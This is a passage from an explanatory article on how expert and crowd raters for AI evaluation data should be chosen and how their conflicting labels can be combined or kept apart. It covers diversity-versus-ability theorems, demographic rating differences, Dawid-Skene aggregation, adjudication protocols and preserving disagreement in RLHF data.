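| 50, 55, 90 | 341.67 | 316.67 | 25 |
| 60, 65, 88 | 269.67 | 148.67 | 121 |

In the second row, a more extreme third expert more than doubles the spread, but individual error rises even more, so the panel gets worse. In the third row, all three experts score ten points higher than in the first. The spread is unchanged, but the panel's score is now off by 11 points. More spread therefore helps only if individual error doesn't rise with it, as Krogh and Vedelsby state.

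A project can calculate the spread without knowing the right answer. Because the panel's squared error can't be negative, the average squared error of the individual experts must be at least as large as the spread. If three experts give a plan 50, 55 and 78, their root-mean-square error is at least 12 points (the square root of 148.67), whatever the correct score is. A small spread doesn't show that the experts are accurate, since they may all give 50 and all be wrong.

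To see what to recruit for, it helps to look at the error a panel can expect over many items, which Page writes as:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n + covariance × (n − 1) / n

Unlike the formula for the effective number of raters, this one covers raters who differ in accuracy. Each term is an average across the n raters, and the covariance measures how far two raters' errors rise and fall together. Suppose the lead expert's errors have a variance of 100 and no rater has a constant bias. If the lead's ratings are averaged with those of an equally accurate colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the lead's, the variance of the average's errors is (100 + 100 + 2 × 80) / 4 = 90. With an outsider whose errors have a variance of 150 but a correlation of only 0.1 with the lead's, it is about 69, even though the outsider is less accurate than the colleague. With an outsider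 whose errors have a variance of 300 and no correlation with the lead's, it is 400 / 4 = 100, the same as for the lead alone.

### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the best individuals.

Hong and Page's problem solvers were simple search rules in a computer simulation. The simulation had 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each rule had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved ahead whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. In a typical run, the best rule averaged 87.3 alone and the worst averaged 84.3. When rules took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, the ten best reached 93.2 and ten random ones reached 94.7. The best rules had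 similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

The accompanying theorem assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, and that a single solver has the highest average performance. It also assumes that whenever one solver gets stuck, another can improve on the result. Hong and Page proved that, under these assumptions, a random group from a large enough pool will beat an equally large group of the pool's best performers.

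Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that this result does little more than restate its assumptions. If six different solvers are drawn by rolling a die, fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and the assumptions guarantee that the six together always succeed. Ten thousand rolls will include the best solver far more than 50 times, so the "best fifty" are 50 copies of one solver, which must sometimes fail under the assumptions. The random group wins because it contains everyone, including the best solver. An employer can't clone job applicants, so Thompson concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to hiring. Thompson also found that the original theorem was false without the extra assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

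Thompson also reran the simulation. The random groups won again, but groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median random group. This is hard to explain if that kind of diversity caused the random groups' advantage. A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an "ability trumps diversity" theorem from revised assumptions. If changing the assumptions can reverse the conclusion, a project can't rely on either theorem to decide whom to hire.

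Two features of the simulation also make it a poor model of grading. The solvers hardly differed in ability, so choosing them at random sacrificed little ability. Every solver could also tell whether a new solution was better than the old one, which is what graders disagree about. The simulation more closely resembles fault-finding, where if one expert notices a lethal drug dose in a treatment plan, the others can look it up and agree. A panel can therefore benefit from its most observant member on each case. Experts scoring a story from 0 to 100 have no such way to recognise the best judgement.

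### Kinds of difference between experts

Hong and Page distinguish differences in how people approach a problem from differences in identity, such as ethnicity, age or gender. Their argument concerns the approach, and identity matters to it only insofar as the two go together. For an expert panel, several kinds of difference could matter:

| Difference | Errors it might expose | Main limitation |
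|---|---|---|
| Training or school of thought | Assumptions that one school treats as settled | The disagreement may reflect two defensible positions |
| Specialty | Mistakes on cases the lead seldom sees | The specialist may be weaker on the lead's usual cases |
| Information available | Wrong guesses about missing context | The better-informed rater may judge a different question from the one the AI system faced |
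| Incentives | Leniency towards an employer's product, or haste in work paid by the item | A rater with the opposite incentive may have the opposite slant |
| Lived experience | Harms or meanings that outsiders overlook | One person's experience may be unusual |
| Demographic group | Errors related to experiences common in the group | Membership says little about any one person's experience |

The evidence on training is suggestive at best, because only one psychiatrist represented each of the three outlooks in the chatbot study. Disagreement rates were similar across HealthBench's specialties, but a project choosing a second expert would need to know whether two physicians from different specialties disagree more than two from the same one, and these rates don't show that.

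The evidence for varying the information raters have is somewhat better, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context. A second expert who can read the patient's full record may therefore catch errors that even a differently trained expert would make from the same short message. The case for varying incentives is mostly common sense. A physician employed by the company that sells a chatbot has a reason to pass borderline answers that an independent physician with identical training lacks.

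### Do demographic groups judge differently?

Researchers have studied demographic differences in much more detail, mainly among paid members of the public. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE to see whether groups differ in how harmful they find AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images, with the prompts that produced them, and scored how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

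If two groups judged alike, a member of one would be as likely to give the higher score as a member of the other, a probability of 0.5:

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A Black rater scores higher than a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A woman scores higher than a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A Gen Z rater scores higher than a Gen X rater | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences were statistically significant, but the one between age groups is too small to matter in practice. Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed more with one another. Black Gen Z raters, for example, agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as with everyone else. However, agreement across the whole study was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If Black Gen Z raters agreed with outsiders at about that level, their agreement with one another was still only about 0.33.

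Rastogi and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, drawn either from one group or from all the others. Of 450 images that might show bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that the comparison panel would probably have passed. A developer might well want to know about those images. But the researchers had chosen images that had divided earlier raters, so the share would probably be smaller in an ordinary set.

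Rastogi and colleagues suggest that a diverse pool can also catch harms that conventional safety checks miss, because raters trained in safety policy had passed many images that the pool found harmful. The way the researchers chose the images weakens this comparison. Each image already had six votes, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy raters. The researchers gave priority to images with a 3–3 split, where two policy raters had voted "unsafe" and three had voted "safe", so the selection favoured images that most policy raters had passed. The researchers also didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background.

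Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the same 637 raters and 1,000 images, so their findings are not independent confirmation. On a scale from 0 to 4, women rated the harm to themselves at 0.98 on average and men at 0.77. Black raters averaged 1.09 and White raters 0.70. Most raters thought the images would harm others more than themselves, but this gap was smaller for women than for men.

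Group differences in Wang and colleagues' study don't seem to come mainly from people recognising harms to their own group. To test whether women reacted more strongly to images of women, the researchers removed the 350 sexual and gender-related images. The difference between men's and women's gaps hardly changed (0.140 points, compared with 0.155 before). Removing 200 images related to race or nationality made just as little difference to the comparison between White and other raters. Some of the difference may be general strictness, which would be less useful for finding blind spots than noticing particular harms that others miss.

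*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues, 2022), a study of chatbot safety, found that women's ratings resembled one another and differed from men's, and that US raters agreed among themselves more than Indian raters did. When the researchers repeated the exercise four months later, 11 of the 19 raters who took part both times contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Part of the apparent difference between any two raters may therefore be occasion noise.

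### Why group averages say little about individuals

On other questions, groups of raters hardly differ. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two actions in realistic dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a particular trait, such as empathy.

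| Trait | Women | Men | Raters from England | US raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 50% | 46% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% |

Age mattered slightly more in one case. People aged 18 to 34 favoured empathy in 47% of their choices, compared with 41% for those aged 45 to 54. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the rates as consistent across groups, but note that most raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

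Groups with similar averages could still disagree on individual dilemmas. Two groups might each choose the empathetic action in 42 of 100 dilemmas, but never in the same one. The study shows that these groups had similar overall leanings in advice dilemmas, but a project would need to compare their answers case by case to see whether they also had similar blind spots.

Even where group averages differ, they may help little in predicting a particular rater's labels. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment or intimacy. The researchers trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, then added either the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number that let the model learn that person's habits.

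When the model had seen a person's other labels in training, demographic information helped a little and the person's identification number helped much more. Adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For people the model had never seen, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The gains from demographics for familiar raters came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes, which let the model identify them individually. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar result for toxic comments with a different kind of model in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

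This is compatible with the differences in DIVE. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a probability of 0.57 corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups' averages. With groups of equal size, group membership would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in scores. A difference that small can change the verdict on some borderline images when a project averages many raters, but it is almost no help in predicting whether one candidate will catch another's mistakes.

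### Finding raters' rules in their labels

If background is a weak guide to how someone judges, a project can look at the rater's labels instead. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) developed a way to infer the rules a rater seems to follow, without asking the rater to explain them. They call the result an annotator policy model.

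A language model compiles a list of features that might matter for safety, such as a mention of ammunition. Software then records which features are present in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. For each rater, an algorithm looks for simple rules, made of combinations of these features, that predict the label "unsafe". Texts that match none of the rules count as safe. Because all the raters' rules draw on the same list, a developer can see which rules one rater follows and another doesn't.

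Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on two copies of GPT-4o, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. From the labels alone, the method found only drug-related rules for the copy that treated weapons as safe, and only weapon-related rules for the other. Real differences are rarely this clear. Across five AI raters and two datasets, the models matched 71–83% of labels. The version that produces explicit rules caught only 47–78% of the cases that a rater had called unsafe, so its rules left out much of each rater's judgement.

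The method was still informative about people. Oesterling and colleagues applied it to 123 raters who had each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and compared their rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. They found three main patterns:

| What some raters did | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the chatbot replied safely | They misunderstood the task | Clearer instructions or training |
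| Labelled a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing | The policy didn't say whether changing the subject was enough | A clearer policy |
| Labelled a reply unsafe because the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic | The policy didn't cover this case | A clearer policy |

Some misunderstandings may have come from careless raters, because Orlikowski and colleagues kept only 104 raters from the same dataset after applying its creators' quality filter. Oesterling and colleagues also found rules that differed between demographic groups. For example, college-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while less educated raters accepted it. Oesterling and colleagues attribute such differences to values, but warn against using them to predict an individual's decisions.

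An expert panel could use the same method if each expert labels a few hundred items. In the psychiatric study, the method might have revealed Rater C's rule about disclaimers without any interviews. But it can find only rules about things on its list, and a panel that overlooks a drug interaction might not think to add it to the list.

### Choosing an expert panel

It is sensible to choose a second rater who can catch the errors that the lead expert is most likely to make. If the lead has treated only adults, a paediatrician is the obvious choice and would probably add more than another physician who treats adults but differs in age or nationality. If the lead belongs to one school of therapy, someone from another school could show which of the lead's judgements depend on it. Demographic background matters more when the question is partly how people experience an output, such as whether an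 image is demeaning, than when it is whether a drug dose is lethal.

Recruiting for different errors is only a guess about how people will judge, so the project should then test it. This requires a pilot set of items with answers that don't come from the lead expert, such as past cases with known outcomes. Suppose the lead gets 20 of 100 yes/no items wrong, and two candidates label the same items:

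| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own errors | 15 | 25 |
| Errors shared with the lead | 12 | 6 |
| Lead's errors that the candidate gets right | 8 | 14 |
| Items that only the candidate gets wrong | 3 | 19 |
| Disagreements with the lead | 11 | 33 |

If the candidates' errors were unrelated to the lead's, A would share about three of the lead's 20 errors (15%) and B about five. A shares far more than that, so A probably has some of the same blind spots. B makes more mistakes overall but catches nearly twice as many of the lead's errors. Choosing the more accurate candidate, or the one who agreed more with the lead, would mean choosing A and missing more of the lead's errors.

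Using B also takes more work, because someone has to investigate 33 disagreements, 19 of which are B's own mistakes. That may be worthwhile for treatment plans but not for customer service replies. A pilot of this size also gives only a rough estimate of the share of the lead's errors that B catches, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%.

Without known answers, a project can measure only how often each candidate disagrees with the lead. This can rule out a candidate who nearly always agrees with the lead, but it can't distinguish one who catches the lead's errors from one who is careless.

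Nearly all the evidence on demographic differences comes from crowd raters judging harm, offence or social dilemmas. Professional training might make experts from different backgrounds judge more alike, or it might create new and stronger differences between them, such as schools of thought. Researchers could test this by having several experts from each of two schools of thought label the same cases with known outcomes, then checking whether experts from the same school share more errors than experts from different schools.

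## How should conflicting labels be combined, and when should they be kept apart?

A project that recruits a second rater to catch different errors will end up with conflicting labels. One expert may pass a treatment plan that another fails, but training and testing usually need one label per item. Developers usually aggregate the labels, which means combining them into a single label or score. Aggregation makes sense when an item has a correct label that raters sometimes miss, but less sense when experts disagree because they hold different professional views.

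### Votes and averages

For the legal experts' scores of 1, 5 and 5 from *AIReg-Bench*, a majority vote gives 5 and averaging gives 3.7. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) point out in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that a majority rule can eliminate a minority view, while averaging only weakens it. Which is better depends on why one expert gave a 1. If that expert misread the excerpt, the vote is right and the average is more than a point too low. If that expert spotted a violation the others missed, both results are wrong, though the average is closer.

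A developer can also keep the labels separate and train on each one as its own example. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) explains that, for yes/no labels, this amounts to training on the share of raters who gave each answer. A reply that two of three raters call unsafe then counts as 67% unsafe, so the model can learn that the case is doubtful.

All three methods give every rater equal weight. Raykar and colleagues were building software to detect cancer in medical images, using labels from radiologists who ranged from leading specialists to novices. If one specialist is right and several novices make the same mistake, the novices outvote the specialist. Giving better raters more weight would help, but a project often can't tell who they are because it doesn't know the right answers, and confirming whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer takes a biopsy.

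### The Dawid-Skene model

While studying errors in patient records, Dawid and Skene showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. Raykar and colleagues later extended the model so that it also trains a classifier.

For a yes/no question such as whether a reply is unsafe, each rater has two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that the rater calls unsafe, and specificity is the share of truly safe replies that the rater calls safe. The method starts by treating the share of "unsafe" votes for each reply as the chance that it is unsafe. It then alternates between two steps:

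1. Estimate the raters from the replies. A rater's sensitivity is the sum of the chances for the replies that the rater called unsafe, divided by the sum of the chances for all replies. Specificity works the same way with the chances of being safe.
2. Estimate the replies from the raters. Bayes' theorem combines the labels on each reply with the raters' estimated rates and the overall share of unsafe replies, which gives a new chance that the reply is unsafe.

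The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. As they repeat, influence shifts from raters who often disagree with the emerging consensus to those who usually agree with it.

Here is the second step for one reply. Two lenient raters have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, so they miss many unsafe replies but rarely raise a false alarm. Both say "safe". A strict rater, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, says "unsafe". Suppose that half of all replies are unsafe (an even prior). The chance of getting these three labels is:

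if the reply is unsafe: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144

if the reply is safe: 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.271

chance that it is unsafe = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.271) = 0.35

A majority vote would record only "safe". The 35% is more useful because the developer can weigh it against how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe reply is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, the developer should withhold any reply with more than a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being unsafe. With a lower prior, where only 10% of replies are unsafe, the same three labels give a chance of 5.6%, and the developer should release this reply.

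### When most raters share an error

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters make errors independently once the true answer is fixed. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true in general. They also assume that each rater is equally accurate on every kind of case, although they note that some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion.

When most of the raters share a blind spot, the method can turn against the one who is right. Suppose three experts check 1,000 treatment plans. All three catch 100 plans with obvious dangers and pass 800 safe ones. Another 100 plans contain a drug interaction that only Expert C knows about, so C calls them dangerous while A and B pass them. C is right about every plan, and A and B miss half of the dangerous ones. Running the two steps on these labels gives:

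| Round | Chance that an interaction plan is dangerous, at the start | A's and B's estimated sensitivity | C's estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 11% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 99% | 89% |
| Final | about 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Truth | 100% | 50% | 100% |

In this example the chance is squared in every round, so it soon becomes negligible. The method ends up scoring A and B as perfect and treating C's warnings as false alarms. Averaging would have left a 33% warning on each plan with the interaction, but the more sophisticated method removes that warning and gives the developer a wrong answer with high confidence.

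Known answers can help, but the method may need many of them. If the developer knows from patient records that 20 of the 100 interaction plans were dangerous, the method still estimates only about a 6% chance that each of the other 80 is dangerous. With 60 known answers, its results for the rest match C's judgment. Raykar and colleagues also let a developer set the method in advance to treat a particular expert as reliable. That works if the developer already knows to trust C.

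The labels alone can't show whether C is right, because C would have given the same labels if C were overcautious about these plans, so someone has to ask C for a reason.

### Adjudication

Adjudication means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further expert's decision. Unlike a formula for combining labels, it can take the raters' reasons into account. In the drug example, C could name the interaction and the others could look it up.

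Having a third expert decide only the disputed items can also save labeling work. Suppose two raters each label 90% of yes/no items correctly and make their errors independently. They agree on the right label for 81% of items, agree on the wrong one for 1%, and disagree on the other 18%. If a third expert who is also right 90% of the time decides the disputed items, total accuracy is 81% + 0.9 × 18% = 97.2%. A majority vote of all three would be equally accurate, but the third expert would have to label every item instead of 18% of them.

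Sending only disputes to an adjudicator has two weaknesses. First, the adjudicator never sees the items on which both raters made the same mistake. These are 1% of items here, but there would be far more if the raters shared a blind spot. Second, a single expert's outlook decides all the contested cases. If Rater C from the psychiatric study had settled every dispute about disclaimers, the final labels would have followed C's standard as closely as if C had been the only rater.

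### A working protocol

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a protocol that deals with part of the second weakness. It produces labels for testing how AI systems report the news, including whether they cite good sources and whether they are politically neutral. Senior experts explain how they judge sample responses, and a small internal team turns their reasoning into written standards. The labelling then goes as follows:

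1. Experts who mostly had no part in writing the standards label the same responses without seeing one another's labels.
2. A senior expert adjudicates each disagreement.
3. If experts keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team treats this as a sign that the definition or the scale is unclear, and revises it.
4. If the disagreement seems to reflect what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", a larger group of experts considers the case under the same guidelines.
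5. If the larger group can't agree either, it takes a majority vote.

The aim was a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 between experts. The team first measured agreement on a validation set, then on a separate test set:

| Judgement | Alpha, validation set | Alpha, test set (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.82 | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.93 | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) |
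| Whether the response is neutral | 0.79 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) |
| Which way a non-neutral response leans | 0.68 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) |

Each of these figures measures agreement between two experts on a test set of about 100 to 160 items. Agreement on source type is clearly above the target. Agreement on state control and neutrality also meets the target, but the intervals extend well below 0.67. Agreement on political lean falls just short. The drop for state control may reflect the rare-label problem described earlier, since few sources in the test set were state-controlled. All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, so they have an interest in showing that experts can apply the standards consistently.

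The figures measure agreement before adjudication, so they test whether the standards are clear, not whether the senior expert or the larger group decided well. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels, and that forcing each case into one label removes ambiguity that may matter. They plan to record that ambiguity in future.

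Steps 3 and 4 are the most useful part of the protocol, because they treat an unclear standard differently from a real difference of opinion. But the vote in step 5 produces a label without showing that the minority was wrong. A case of reasonable pluralism may not need a single label.

### What are the raters for?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide how to treat disagreement before it collects any labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one standard that the project has written down. Disagreement is then a problem to fix, either in how someone applied the guidelines or in the guidelines themselves. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. Disagreement is then part of the result, and a majority vote would remove the differences the project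 set out to record.

They illustrated the difference with 60 raters, who judged whether 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Each group of 20 had different instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

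Telling raters to apply criteria made a difference only when the criteria were detailed. Raters given only a short definition seem to have relied on their own views. Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets have this problem, with labels that neither follow one standard nor properly survey opinion. The psychiatrists' rubric, which did not cover missing disclaimers, may have had the same problem.

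Detailed guidelines can still be wrong, and if one expert writes them, that expert's blind spot can spread to 20 raters. But writing the standard down lets outsiders read it and object.

Röttger and colleagues also estimate that a representative opinion survey needs dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, which is more than an expert panel can usually supply.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible reasons for a developer to listen to raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Under "extension", raters apply the developer's own standard to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under "evidence", they know something the developer doesn't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", they represent the public and have some right to decide.

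| Role of the raters | Coyne's example | How to combine labels | Should raters agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | One label, which the developer may overrule | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | Whether advice on a medication dose is correct | One label is usually enough | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's views | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive | Keep the share who gave each answer | Not necessarily |
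| Authority | Whether to take a position on a political controversy | By a fair procedure, with majority rule as a starting point | Not necessarily |

Mixing these roles can undermine a project. If a developer wants to learn what a community finds offensive but drops the raters who disagree with the developer's own labels, the results will show what the developer finds offensive instead. A company could also mislead the public by saying that it deferred to independent raters when it had selected and corrected them until they agreed with it.

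For expert panels, the case for a single factual label is weaker than Coyne suggests, because it relies on Condorcet's reasoning about majorities, which requires the raters' errors to be largely independent. The distinction between evidence and authority is more useful. A project chooses experts for what they know, so their votes are evidence about whether a dose is dangerous. But they don't represent the public, so outvoting a third psychiatrist on a question of values doesn't give two others the right to settle it. On such questions, the company can set its own policy and take responsibility for it, or it can consult the people the system will affect.

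Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and handling each according to its purpose. A single score for "boundaries" combines a factual question (whether a reply says it comes from an AI), a policy question (whether every reply should say so) and a question for users (whether the wording feels cold). Splitting the judgement doesn't settle how much each part should count, so Coyne says to ask again who should decide that.

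### The case for preserving disagreement

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement even when doing so doesn't improve a model's performance, because such disagreement reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Yet most major public preference datasets have only one rater per item or reduce several raters' labels to one. When a dataset records only the winning answer, training rewards a model as strongly for a decisive answer that split the raters as for one they all preferred. Xu and colleagues want dataset creators to publish every rater's label.

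Their argument is convincing for matters of taste or values, but less so when the question has a right answer. If two of three experts miss a dangerous drug interaction, the developer should keep their labels as a record of what experts overlook, but the system shouldn't treat "this plan is safe" as one of several reasonable views. Xu and colleagues also exclude errors from the variation they want to protect, so their argument applies only after someone has separated errors from legitimate differences. They admit that doing so reliably is still hard.

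Fazelpour and Fleisher's position suits expert panels better. They want to protect only relevant disagreement, which they argue is valuable on factual questions too because it can bring out evidence and assumptions that a quick consensus would miss. On this view, C's lone dissent about the drug interaction is worth preserving because it gives the others a reason to check.

The main practical objection to keeping labels apart is that a deployed system must still act. A chatbot can't both include a disclaimer in a reply and leave it out. Xu and colleagues accept this and draw a comparison with a court, which issues one binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer can likewise choose one policy for the system and keep the separate labels and reasons on file. If users later turn out to ignore referrals, or new evidence supports the minority view, the developer can revisit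 the dispute without hiring the experts again.

Separate labels can also lead to a better action than any combined score would. Suppose Rater A gives a reply a 4 because it refers the user to a doctor, and Rater C gives it a 2 because it lacks a disclaimer. The developer can't tell from the average of 3 what to change. With both reasons, the developer can see that adding a one-sentence disclaimer might satisfy both psychiatrists.

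### Five ways of handling the same disagreements

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, tested how the choice of method affects a trained model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each person rated five responses to prompts related to gender, written by a model without safety filtering. They used a five-point scale to rate how far they agreed that each response was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 raters per response. Raters of the same response gave different scores about 85% of the time.

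The researchers found several demographic differences, after accounting for the other characteristics they had recorded:

| Comparison | Quality | Odds ratio for a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
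| Black raters compared with White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black raters compared with White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

The odds ratio of 0.82 in the first result implies that if 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but it is the odds that are 18% lower, not the score. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

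They then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings for each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher in models trained on White raters' ratings than in those trained on Black raters'. The groups that saw more emotional awareness in the responses therefore produced models with slightly less of it, perhaps because ratings from people who are already satisfied change a model less.

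For the experiment on disagreement, Ali and colleagues prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared the trained models with untrained versions:

| Method | What the training data kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rater's label | −0.242 |
| Averaging | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
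| One rater | A single rater's label for each response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only the responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is informative, and that majority votes and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

The methods did not use equal amounts of data, however. The definitions in the supplement to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* imply that the first method used all 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the next three had one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Full consensus would have left only about 260 responses, given how often raters disagreed. The researchers equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups, but they don't describe doing so here.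 Full consensus may therefore have done poorly mostly because it left so little training data, and the larger amount of data could also explain part of the advantage of keeping all the ratings.

Comparing majority voting with averaging is fairer, since both used one label per response, and averaging did much better. But this was a weak form of majority voting, because it picks one of the ratings at random when there is no majority, such as when two raters differ or three raters give three different scores. With about three raters and a five-point scale, this must have happened often, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than one rater's label. The result might have been different with seven raters or a yes/no question.

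Averaging also achieved about 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating, even though an average hides who disagreed and how strongly. The experiment therefore supports using all the labels, but it provides little evidence that a model learns more when they stay separate.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses, and the participants didn't judge the models. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, on average across toxicity and emotional awareness. This is reasonable support for a broad measure of toxicity. But the study was about how people's standards differ, and scores from a single AI judge can't show whether the raters in the minority would have preferred the models trained on all the ratings.

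The one-rater result may not apply to a project with only one expert. A single label per response achieved 60% of the reduction that all the ratings did, but those labels came from many different people, not from one expert who labelled everything. The participants were also members of the public, and nobody has shown that the five methods would rank the same way for physicians or lawyers.

### How to sort disputes

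The best way to handle a conflict depends on its cause, and a pair of labels doesn't reveal the cause. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The chatbot says yes, at the dose on the packet, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain continues. The criterion is "gives safe advice". One physician passes the reply and another fails it. There are at least four possible explanations:

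| Cause | In this case | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The second physician misread the dose | The rater withdraws the label after rereading the reply or checking a fact | Correct the label, and check the rater's other labels on similar cases |
| Unclear criterion | One thinks "safe" means free of false statements, and the other thinks it requires a list of warnings | The raters explain the criterion differently | Rewrite or split the criterion, then relabel the items it affects |
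| Missing context | One imagines a healthy 30-year-old, and the other an older patient with kidney disease | The labels converge when both raters get the same details about the user | Add the details, or judge whether the chatbot should have asked for them |
| Difference of principle | One thinks adults should get a direct answer, and the other thinks a chatbot should never advise on medicines without asking questions first | The labels still differ when the facts, criterion and context are the same | Keep both labels with their reasons, and let the person responsible for the system choose and publish a policy |

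It makes sense to run the checks in the order of the rows, because rereading takes only a minute and settling a dispute over principle may require a meeting. This order also keeps raters from defending a misreading as a matter of principle. Missing context deserves a separate check because the HealthBench physicians disagreed about twice as often when a question lacked context.

The project should ask both raters for their reasons, separately and before they discuss the case. If it questions only the one who disagrees with the lead expert, it will find only that person's slips. And if a junior rater changes a label after hearing the senior rater's view, the junior rater may be deferring rather than correcting a mistake. The project should keep the original labels, since a rater's slips may later reveal a pattern.

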